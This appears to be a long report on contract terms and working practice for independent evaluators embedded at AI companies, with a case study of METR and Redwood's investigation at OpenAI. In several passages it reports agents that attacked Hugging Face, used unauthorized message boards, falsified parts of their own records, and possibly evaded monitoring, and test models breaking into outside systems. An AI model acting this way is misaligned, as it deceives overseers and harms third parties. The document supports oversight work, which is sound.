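The schedule needs some slack too. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and ended up spending six, over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an assessment could end when the evaluators have completed agreed tests, with a maximum length so that the company can plan. A scope clause could read:

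> The evaluator will test the claims in Schedule A and may follow any evidence that bears on them. If the company delivers agreed material late, the end date moves later by the same number of days.

The easiest way to define access is to match what a particular group of employees can see. For METR, Anthropic used the access of its own risk assessment teams as the standard. The company can then list exceptions, and the evaluator can object to any that would make the test pointless. If the agreement promises only "appropriate access", the two sides will disagree about what that covers as soon as the evaluator asks for a file.

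Nobody can predict every file an evaluator will need, so the contract should also say how to ask for more:

> Evaluators have the same access as the company's risk assessment team, except for the categories in Schedule B. The company will answer requests for further access within three business days and give a written reason for any refusal. Evaluators may report which kinds of access the company refused.

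Three days may be too short for a request that raises privacy or export questions. In that case the company can give a date for its answer, but it shouldn't be able to leave the request open until the engagement ends.

### Confidentiality

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. The effect of such a secrecy clause depends on how the contract defines "confidential information." If the definition covers everything the evaluator learns during the work, it includes the test results, and the firm needs the company's approval to publish them.

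The contract's definition of confidential information should cover specific kinds of material, such as source code, training methods, security details and customer data. It should exclude the evaluator's scores and conclusions, and the existence and main terms of the engagement. A company may reasonably want to keep the engagement secret until it announces a new model, but in that case the contract should give the date the secrecy ends.

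A company can also limit who sees material inside the evaluator's organization, as METR's first embedded test at Anthropic shows. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings two months later. But the embedded person's colleagues need to see enough to check the work, because someone who has spent weeks with a company's engineers may have started to share their assumptions.

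The agreement has to allow some disclosures even if the company objects. Charnock and colleagues recommend preserving whistleblowing rights and agreeing on a procedure for court orders, in which the evaluator warns the company, if the law allows, and asks the court to protect sensitive material. American companies have another reason to mention whistleblowing, because under federal trade secret law they can't collect extra damages or attorney's fees from an individual contractor whose contract leaves out notice of the immunity for reporting suspected crimes to officials.

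> Confidential information means the categories in Schedule C. It does not include the evaluator's conclusions, the existence and dates of the work, or the terms of this agreement. Nothing here prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law to a public authority.

### Approval and redaction

An approval right lets a company block an entire report, while a redaction right lets it remove only particular passages. Companies usually ask for approval because they worry that an evaluator will misunderstand a system or reveal something by accident, but they can catch most such errors by reading a draft.

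SecureBio says that it controls the analysis and wording of its public reports and that developers can't redact results to hide poor performance. But it is in Anthropic's first tier, where it needs approval to publish. Both can be true, because a company can block an entire report without changing its wording. Anthropic has let SecureBio publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report and says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current one.

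Anthropic's argument for approving newcomers' work would justify an approval right that expires, perhaps after the first report or six months. If the right has no end date, the company can keep treating an evaluator as new for as long as the evaluator's findings are inconvenient.

For everyone else, a redaction clause needs a closed list of reasons, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the company misses it. Without that rule, a company can delay a report indefinitely by not answering.

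> The company has 15 business days to mark passages that fall within Schedule C and to say which category applies. It may not remove a finding because the finding is unfavorable. If it does not reply in time, the evaluator may publish. The evaluator may describe each redaction in general terms and say whether it affects the conclusions.

The last sentence protects readers, and companies have already accepted something like it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publicly explain and dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material.

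A company that finds 15 days too short to review a 200-page report can ask to see chapters as the evaluators finish them. It should also have the right to publish a reply, which is a better remedy than redaction when it merely disagrees with the findings.

### Ownership of results

Each side should keep what it brought. The difficult part is making sure that the company doesn't train on the test itself.

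Evaluators can also protect themselves by means other than the contract. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests, but it also keeps some questions entirely private, withholds the answers to others and reports only overall scores. It then compares models' scores on the private questions with their scores on the rest. Suppose an evaluator gives a company 20 of its 200 questions as examples of a flaw. If the repaired model gets 95% of those 20 right but only 60% of the other 180, the company has probably taught the model the examples without fixing the flaw.

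> The evaluator owns its tests and its report. The company may use the findings to improve its models and safeguards, but may not train on the test questions, the answers or records of the evaluator's test runs.

The agreement needs a separate rule for the evaluators' notes. A company may want to own or inspect everything written on its laptops, but evaluators can't work freely if the company can read their unconfirmed suspicions. One solution is to leave the notes with a neutral third party, who releases them only if the two sides dispute a finding or a court demands them.

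### Payment and conflicts of interest

Standard service contracts often make the final payment due when the customer accepts the work. In an evaluation, this lets the company withhold money until it likes the report. The contract should instead fix the fee and the payment dates.

Evaluators disagree about whether to take a developer's money. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and discloses whether it received any funding. METR avoids payment, so it has to raise money elsewhere, which many smaller groups can't do. A fixed, published fee seems acceptable for a narrow test, but it is more worrying when the developer provides most of the evaluator's income.

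Other financial ties between an evaluator and a developer can be worth far more than the fee. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But a possible sale could influence anyone who owns shares in an evaluator, so the contract should require both sides to disclose any talks about one.

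Companies have legitimate concerns about conflicts as well. An evaluator may own shares in a rival, take money from one, or have staff who are applying for jobs there. The duty to disclose should therefore run both ways:

> The company will pay a fixed fee on the dates in Schedule D, whatever the evaluator finds. Each side will disclose any investment, job negotiation, possible acquisition or other business that a reasonable reader would want to know about, and the evaluator may publish a summary.

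### Working for rivals

One idea in the October negotiations was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The effect of this rule would have depended on whether "evaluators" meant people or organizations. A ban on organizations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups could have replaced it. Such a ban could also have ruled out a report like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on confidential information from four companies.

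A ban on individuals is less burdensome and addresses the real danger, that someone remembers a rival's training method. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor, and point out that some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But that rule is meant to discourage examiners from going easy on a future employer, and doesn't stop them from taking secrets to a rival bank.

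A long ban on joining competitors would also make evaluators hard to recruit and might not be enforceable in California. A short gap between embedded assignments is easier to defend because evaluators remain free to change jobs, and their employer can pay them to do other work during the gap.

> A person who has seen material in Schedule E will not do embedded work for another developer during this engagement or for three months afterwards. The evaluator's staff who have not seen that material may do such work.

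Three months is only an example, since a release date stops being sensitive once the model is out, while a new training method may remain valuable for years. The schedule should be short. If it lists everything the evaluator sees, a small organization will soon run out of people it can send.

### Talking to staff

Employees can explain what the documents leave out, and they sometimes contradict the documents. They can also be wrong, or reveal something unrelated to the evaluation. Some may raise complaints that they have never taken to their managers. Company lawyers also worry that a casual remark will turn up in a lawsuit.

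OpenAI's agreement with Apollo addresses these worries. If employees who aren't on an approved list contact Apollo's evaluators, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before it publishes what employees say.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what they show. If Apollo can't get the logs, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

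Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to answer. But OpenAI can still decide both whether to confirm a fact and whether to release the records that would prove it. The request may also expose the employee, since perhaps only three people knew about the monitor.

Anthropic chose a more open arrangement and encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Something in between would let any employee talk privately while still protecting the company from rumors:

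> Any employee may speak privately with the evaluators, who will not name or quote them without permission. Before publishing a fact known only from interviews, the evaluators will give the company ten business days to confirm or correct it. If the company does neither and two employees reported the fact independently, the evaluators may publish it as unconfirmed. The company will not try to identify employees who spoke with the evaluators.

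OpenAI would probably object to publishing anything unconfirmed. It could ask for the right to show the evaluator contrary records before publication, which would be better for everyone than simply refusing. Evaluators can also protect their sources by requesting a month of logs from several monitors, instead of only the two weeks and the one monitor that an employee mentioned.

### Indemnity and insurance

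An *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses, matters when a test harms an outsider. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and broken into the systems of three organizations. ITPro reported that misconfigurations by a testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a victim sues after such an accident, the developer and the testing firm will each want the other to pay.

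A large company's standard contract may require the evaluator to accept unlimited liability, but this protects the company less than it appears to. Suppose a nonprofit with $4 million in the bank and a $2 million insurance policy leaks a secret worth $500 million. The company can recover at most about $6 million, whatever the contract says. The clause mainly deters careful evaluators, because reckless ones will sign anyway.

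An evaluator's insurance may not cover a broad indemnity, because professional liability policies often exclude obligations that the insured took on only by contract. The evaluator should therefore send the draft agreement to its insurer before signing. It should also ask whether the policy covers damage done by an AI agent, which a policy written for consultants may not address.

It makes sense for each side to pay for the risks it controls. The company knows what its model can do and can approve the test plan, while the evaluator controls its own people and equipment.

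> Each side will cover third parties' claims caused by its own breach of this agreement. The company will cover claims caused by tests that the evaluator ran as approved. The evaluator's total liability is limited to the amount of insurance it must carry under Schedule F, except for deliberate theft or disclosure.

An evaluator that supplies the test environment should have to show that the environment is sealed off before anyone connects a model to it. Public universities that can't legally promise to cover claims can instead offer to take responsibility for their employees' negligence, to the extent state law allows.

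### Retaliation

A company might respond to an unflattering report by suing the evaluator or cutting off their accounts. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contractual safe harbor, in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. To protect the company, anyone who goes outside that scope or ignores the security rules loses the safe harbor.

The promise should also cover the company's employees. OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

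> The company will not sue, suspend or otherwise penalize anyone for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, or for reporting findings or speaking to the evaluators as this agreement allows.

An evaluator who suspects retaliation will usually struggle to prove it, because the company can give some other reason for suspending an account. The contract can help by requiring the company to state its reason in writing within a day or two of the suspension. It can also send disputes to a private arbitrator who has agreed in advance to hear them quickly, since a court may take longer than the whole engagement.

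### Early exit

Companies want to be able to leave if an evaluator breaches security or the work becomes too disruptive, and evaluators want to be able to resign if the company withholds what it promised. Both should have that right, but the contract has to specify what happens to any findings made before either side leaves.

To get four companies to join an untested process, METR offered to let participants withdraw without public disclosure. This may well have been necessary, but it means a fifth company could have joined and left without readers knowing.

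An agreement that lets companies withdraw silently can distort the public record a good deal. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 assessments and find serious problems in five. If the companies in three of those five cases withdraw silently, the public sees 17 reports, two of which describe serious problems. The rate looks like 12% when it is really 25%. If the evaluators could at least announce the three withdrawals, readers would know to be suspicious.

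Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the company can block the findings but the evaluator still discloses the purpose and dates of the work. That is enough for a first pilot with a nervous company. For later work, the evaluator should also be able to report what it had finished:

> Either side may end this agreement with 30 days' notice. The company may suspend a person's access at once for a security breach, but must give written reasons within two business days. The evaluator may publish the dates of the work, the access it had and who ended the agreement, and may report completed findings under the usual redaction rules.

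### When the company chooses the evaluator

Even with all these clauses, the company can decline to sign another agreement. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access comes at a cost.

METR has been unusually candid that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report, including the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report on their Hugging Face investigation. They stand by their conclusions in both reports. Still,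 each of these choices favored the companies, and a less scrupulous evaluator would have made them without disclosing them.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The arrangements for desks and laptops are similar, but METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic wants it there, while a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

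Evaluators have some bargaining power of their own. A company that has advertised its work with METR would be embarrassed if METR resigned and said why, and it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. The talks with Anthropic also moved quickly in October, soon after evaluators published a letter of common demands, though outsiders cannot tell whether the letter was the cause. An academic or a new firm has much less power alone, and gains the most from terms that every evaluator insists on.

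A contract can make it harder to drop an evaluator quietly. It can run for two years instead of four months, so that one bad report doesn't fall just before a renewal, and it can require the company to publish its reasons for ending the work early. It can also move the decision to end the work early from the team under evaluation to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Charnock and colleagues suggest as places to take serious concerns. But those bodies are part of the companies' own governance, and after two years the company can choose another evaluator.

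## Running the engagement without leaks

Leaks usually happen after evaluators have signed a contract listing what they must keep secret, in a chat channel, in a meeting room or on a rented server. METR has published an unusually detailed account of how it prevents leaks, and of two occasions in 2026 when attackers came closer to causing one than it wanted.

### Who knows what

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to a single project group. The levels also cover its funding, its policy work and its relations with developers. Staff put the level at the front of document and channel names so nobody has to remember it, and they can't share a document outside METR unless they explicitly mark it for external sharing. The system mainly prevents accidents, such as pasting a paragraph into the wrong channel. It takes little time, but cautious people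 will tend to choose too high a level, which hides the document from colleagues who could have helped.

The strictest rules cover information about unreleased models, including what they can do, who made them and when METR is testing them. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. This limits what someone could learn by overhearing them or breaking into METR's chat. Each evaluation also gets its own secret copy of METR's testing software, because someone could use the changes researchers make for a model to help identify it.

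These separate project groups probably hinder the research more than any other measure. If a researcher sees a model do something strange that a colleague has seen in another developer's model, the two would normally find out by talking. Under METR's rules, the researcher can't describe what happened, so the colleague doesn't know to ask about it. METR reduces this problem by keeping its methods and test tasks open to more of its staff, who can criticize a test without knowing which model it is for.

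### Rehearsed answers

METR trains new staff one-to-one, with live practice in answering sensitive questions, and gives them standard replies. They need the practice because even an honest denial can reveal confidential information, so METR warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something. If staff deny testing a company's model when they aren't testing it but refuse to comment when they are, a reporter who asks about four companies and gets three denials and one refusal can tell which company's model METR is testing.

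METR's list of easy mistakes also includes meeting names shown on the screen outside a room, poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets about topics where staff may have inside knowledge.

Staff also have to be careful when they talk about AI companies. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, if public information supports it. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because listeners could take them as inside knowledge. This limits what the public can learn from the people who have seen the most unreleased models.

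### Devices, logins and near misses

METR only accepts logins that use a cryptographic key, which a fake login page can't steal the way it can steal a password. Most services also require an approved device, and METR's computers run only approved programs. Automated rules search the logs for signs of a stolen account or unauthorized access to data, and METR escalates any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours.

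These controls protect against phishing, malicious software and, to some extent, dishonest staff. But researchers may have to wait for approval to try a new tool, and an impatient researcher may use a personal machine instead. METR tries to keep the controls lighter for people who work only with public models.

Finally, METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them. If three people in a month call a developer by its real name, for example, the codename rule isn't working. The reviews take time and depend on people admitting their own mistakes. An empty log after a busy few months probably means people have stopped reporting, so a company that checks an evaluator's security should find a few entries reassuring.

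### METR's security incidents

In March 2026, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had put the server on the internet behind a login page, but a flaw in the software, much of which an AI model had written, silently disabled the login. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. The attacker then used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

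METR explained why it took so long to notice. Its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and tests of unreleased models produce so many odd errors that staff had got used to them. The Hugging Face investigation alone used credits worth about two-thirds as much. METR's usage dashboard also didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. Because METR wasn't paying, it received no bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. Developers can fix this last problem by putting a spending limit on every free key they issue.

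In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. During the same period, a bug in its public website for reading test transcripts exposed unpublished data. The database should have held only material from public models, but someone had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. METR took the faulty service down early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found it, and METR paid a reward.

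METR believes that nobody outside saw sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the March findings. METR says the attackers in May interacted with the faulty service but showed no sign of finding the bug. This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing the post to several AI companies it works with. But the account includes embarrassing details that a less candid organization would have left out.

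The separation between public and sensitive work held in March because the stolen key opened only public models, but it failed in May because sensitive transcripts were in the wrong database. METR was lucky that the attackers missed them. A company that gives an evaluator an unreleased model should therefore ask how the evaluator checks that data is stored in the right place, as well as who has permission to see it.

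METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and started watching for unusual use of its keys. In August, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so the organization can afford these measures. A university group with two doctoral students can't hire a security lead and may do better to work on the company's machines, where the company pays for security.

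### Escorts, company laptops and work for rivals

When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, OpenAI had their two researchers escorted on site. CNA reported that the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. An escort can discourage employees from speaking freely, and may learn what the evaluators suspect before they have enough evidence. A reasonable compromise is for the escort to stay with the evaluators near sensitive equipment but wait outside during interviews.

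In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones. A company has good reasons to check for export restrictions or ties to a rival. But it could use the same power to keep out a critic, so it should have to give the evaluator a security or conflict-of-interest reason for each rejection.

Anthropic reduces the risk of leaks to rivals partly by having the six METR employees at Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from the evaluators because they may work for other companies. But it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

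The wall between its teams lets METR work for several developers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. But if its teams at Anthropic and OpenAI each found a similar flaw in monitoring, neither team could simply tell the other, so nobody might notice that the two companies had the same problem. Both companies could agree in advance to let a senior METR employee compare general descriptions of safety flaws, without details of either company's systems.

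### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

Employees are the hardest part of an engagement to control, because they know the company's secrets and evaluators need to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the leaker. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing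 messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for their chats with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers published after they were fired. OpenAI also told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The company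 denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, none of them in writing:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
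- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says that he removed company secrets first and had permission to discuss it with him.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and never removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

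All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

By late October, OpenAI still hadn't said publicly what information the three had mishandled, who had received it or what the further breach was. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. It also isn't publicly known who leaked the story about Astra. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offense. They wanted answers by November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

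Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish, and Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that there can be legal and ethical reasons for silence. Those reasons are weaker for keeping the details from the researchers themselves. A lawyer might still advise against a written explanation, because it could become evidence if the researchers sued. But without an explanation, other employees have no way to learn which conduct to avoid.

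Korbak, who isn't a neutral witness, says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Their fear would be understandable. In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

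### Rules for employees

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They said the company had been making up its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Improvising is understandable in an emergency, but an employee shouldn't lose a job for breaking a rule that hadn't been written yet.

Anthropic's rule for METR is easier for employees to follow than OpenAI's list of people approved to talk to Apollo, because they only have to remember a few forbidden subjects. The list gives OpenAI more control, although OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to others, as Boise State Public Radio reported. An engineer who isn't on the list may still decide it's safest not to reply.

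Either company could give its staff a written rule like this:

> Except for the subjects in Annex 1, you may discuss your work with anyone on the evaluator list. Use the approved channel or meet in private. If you are unsure, ask the named contact, who will answer in writing within one business day. The company will not punish you for following this rule or the contact's answer, even if it later decides the answer was wrong.

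With such a rule, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and Balesni could have pointed to a written answer about his proposal. The rule wouldn't have helped Wang, whose case concerned an inbox.

Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect people who lose a phone. But they destroy records that could clear an innocent employee, and they may conflict with a legal demand to preserve evidence. The company should provide an encrypted channel that keeps messages for a fixed time.

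The named contact shouldn't belong to the team under evaluation, or employees will worry that asking a question marks them as informants. It also shouldn't be the engineer who helps the evaluators every day. Korbak had that job while arguing inside OpenAI that METR might get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Someone senior should settle that kind of disagreement before an engineer has to decide what to put in the next message.

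Employees who talk to an evaluator also need protection during a leak investigation. If security staff can read an employee's chats with an evaluator, the evaluator can't honestly promise to keep that employee's name secret. A company can have an outside lawyer read the chats first and pass on only those relevant to the suspected leak. This is slower, which matters if secrets are still getting out, but the company can suspend the employee's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

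### Signs that an engagement is failing

Most engagements have a canceled meeting or a missing file, usually for ordinary reasons. Either side should worry when the problems pile up and nobody will give a date for fixing them.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancels interviews | A release has taken over everyone's week | Ask for new dates, and record how many interviews took place |
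| Data arrives late or incomplete | An engineer has to extract it by hand | Ask for a count of all the records and compare it with what arrived |
| Employees stop replying | Nobody has told them what they may say | Ask the company to send them the written rule again |
| The company's liaison leaves | Ordinary turnover | Ask for a replacement and a written handover |
| The system changes during the test | The company is fixing or expanding it | Record the version and repeat some of the tests |
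| An evaluator asks for files that seem unrelated | They are following a lead | Ask for a short explanation |
| An evaluator is slow to report a security problem | They are still investigating | Require a first notice within a day, with details later |

Delays do the most damage to short engagements. A two-week wait for data would use up a third of the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

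Incomplete data is harder to notice than late data. Suppose a company says it has delivered all the transcripts from a training run, but its own system counted 12,000 sessions and the evaluator received 11,300 files. A broken export may explain the 700 missing sessions, but the evaluator should find out whether they have something in common, such as the week they ran or an alarm they triggered. The best time to ask for the count is before the files arrive, when nobody yet knows which ones will matter.

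From the first day, evaluators should record what they asked for, when they asked and when they got it. "We requested the logs on March 3 and received them on March 24" is harder to dispute than a complaint that the company was uncooperative. The company should keep the same record, in case the evaluator caused a delay, for example by changing the request. The two sides can compare records halfway through, while they still have time to extend the work or narrow the question.

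## Redacting and publishing the findings

When evaluators finish their tests, they send the company a private draft, and the two sides work out what the public may read. This takes five steps:

1. The company checks the facts and sends corrections, with evidence.
2. It marks passages that would reveal a secret and gives a reason for each.
3. The evaluators accept each redaction, refuse it or suggest other wording.
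4. They write a statement of what the company removed and whether it matters.
5. They publish, and the company can publish a reply.

A company may send its corrections, redactions and complaints together, as edits to one document. The evaluators should ask it to label each edit as one of the three, because they have to fix errors and usually have to remove secrets, but they can ignore complaints about tone.

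Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The monitor checks 12% of agents' sessions, so it would probably have missed this attack." The company could ask for any of three changes:

- It shows that the figure had risen to 90% before the attack. The evaluators have to correct the number and reconsider their conclusion.
- It asks them to withhold the figure, because an attacker could use it. They can write that the monitor checks "a minority" of sessions and would probably have missed the attack, which protects the secret and keeps the conclusion.
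- It proposes "The company could expand its monitoring." This hides the same figure, but readers no longer learn that the monitor would probably have failed.

The last edit softens a conclusion, even if the company calls it a redaction. Redacting a secret is harder to distinguish from softening a conclusion when the secret is the main evidence. In that case, the evaluators can keep the conclusion, say that they can't publish the evidence, and ask a second evaluator with access to check it.

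### Six days at OpenAI

The best public record of this process comes from the Hugging Face investigation. An appendix to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains a timeline of each visit and draft. The three investigators, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, analyzed the data only on OpenAI's premises but edited the report elsewhere. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied free API credits.

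| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 29–31 | First visit, planned as the only one. The investigators start with about 80 transcripts and get about 200 more. The full set of messages between agents arrives late on the last day. |
| August 1–2 | They submit a draft, receive OpenAI's comments and submit a revised draft. |
| August 3 | They propose a wider collection of data but offer to go ahead without it if they can describe the gaps. OpenAI chooses the faster option and invites them back. |
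| August 5–6 | Second visit, to ask how OpenAI had selected the data and to continue the analysis. |
| August 7–14 | They submit a longer report and warn that they may have missed important events. OpenAI sends redactions, confirms the gap and offers more data. |
| August 15–16 | Third visit. OpenAI provides about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300. |
| August 19–24 | They submit two more versions, and OpenAI replies to each with redactions and other edits. |
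| August 26 | They publish on the same day as OpenAI. |

The extra visits greatly improved the report. After the first visit, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. During the second, they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. It then checked about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A factual check should work like this one, in which OpenAI used better evidence to correct an unreliable figure, even though the new figure still meant that most of the activity was missing.

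With the final set, METR could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in its transcripts. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of the record. They found falsifications in at least 96 transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published report would have omitted this finding.

OpenAI also responded to each draft in one to five days, even though the final report was 91 pages long. OpenAI was under unusual pressure to publish, but a company that asks for two months to review a shorter report should have to explain why.

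Some findings are missing because the investigators ran out of time. They ran 12 automated searches across all the transcripts but couldn't read or use much of the analysis from three of the searches, including one for agents evading security checks and monitoring. They also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

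### What the scope left out

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It's a reasonable question, though a finding that the test contributed could also make OpenAI's models look better.

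OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the first because that was when a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store, and the second because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened. The transcripts the investigators read supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope. Almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later.

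OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training as early as May and went on compromising its own systems after July 13, both outside these dates. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. Their report is a good source on what the agents did during one week, but readers can't use it to judge whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, a question that matters in California's suit.

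The agreement left out three questions that METR had wanted it to cover, all from the July proposal reported by The Decoder: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI, rather than the investigators, for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree to it.

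The critic is right about the scope, but OpenAI was more flexible about data than the original terms suggest. It twice invited the investigators back, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI was also still investigating the attack, and a broader inquiry would have taken longer than four weeks.

Anthropic soon offered broader terms for a similar investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would have eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information. The wider period is useful because a company doesn't always know where to look. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported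 incidents at three companies before it realized it had missed a set of sessions, which led it to a fourth incident.

### What OpenAI removed

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything they had learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of the report without a formal right to approve it.

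It used this power fairly sparingly. For example, it removed parts of some agents' names and some figures about the length of the transcripts, but readers still learn that many ran to millions of tokens. These redactions make little difference to anyone trying to understand the attack.

The limit on quotations is more important. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so readers could distinguish them from quotations. But the exact words matter when readers are judging whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong. A fixed number is also a crude way to protect secrets, since it counts harmless passages the same as revealing ones.

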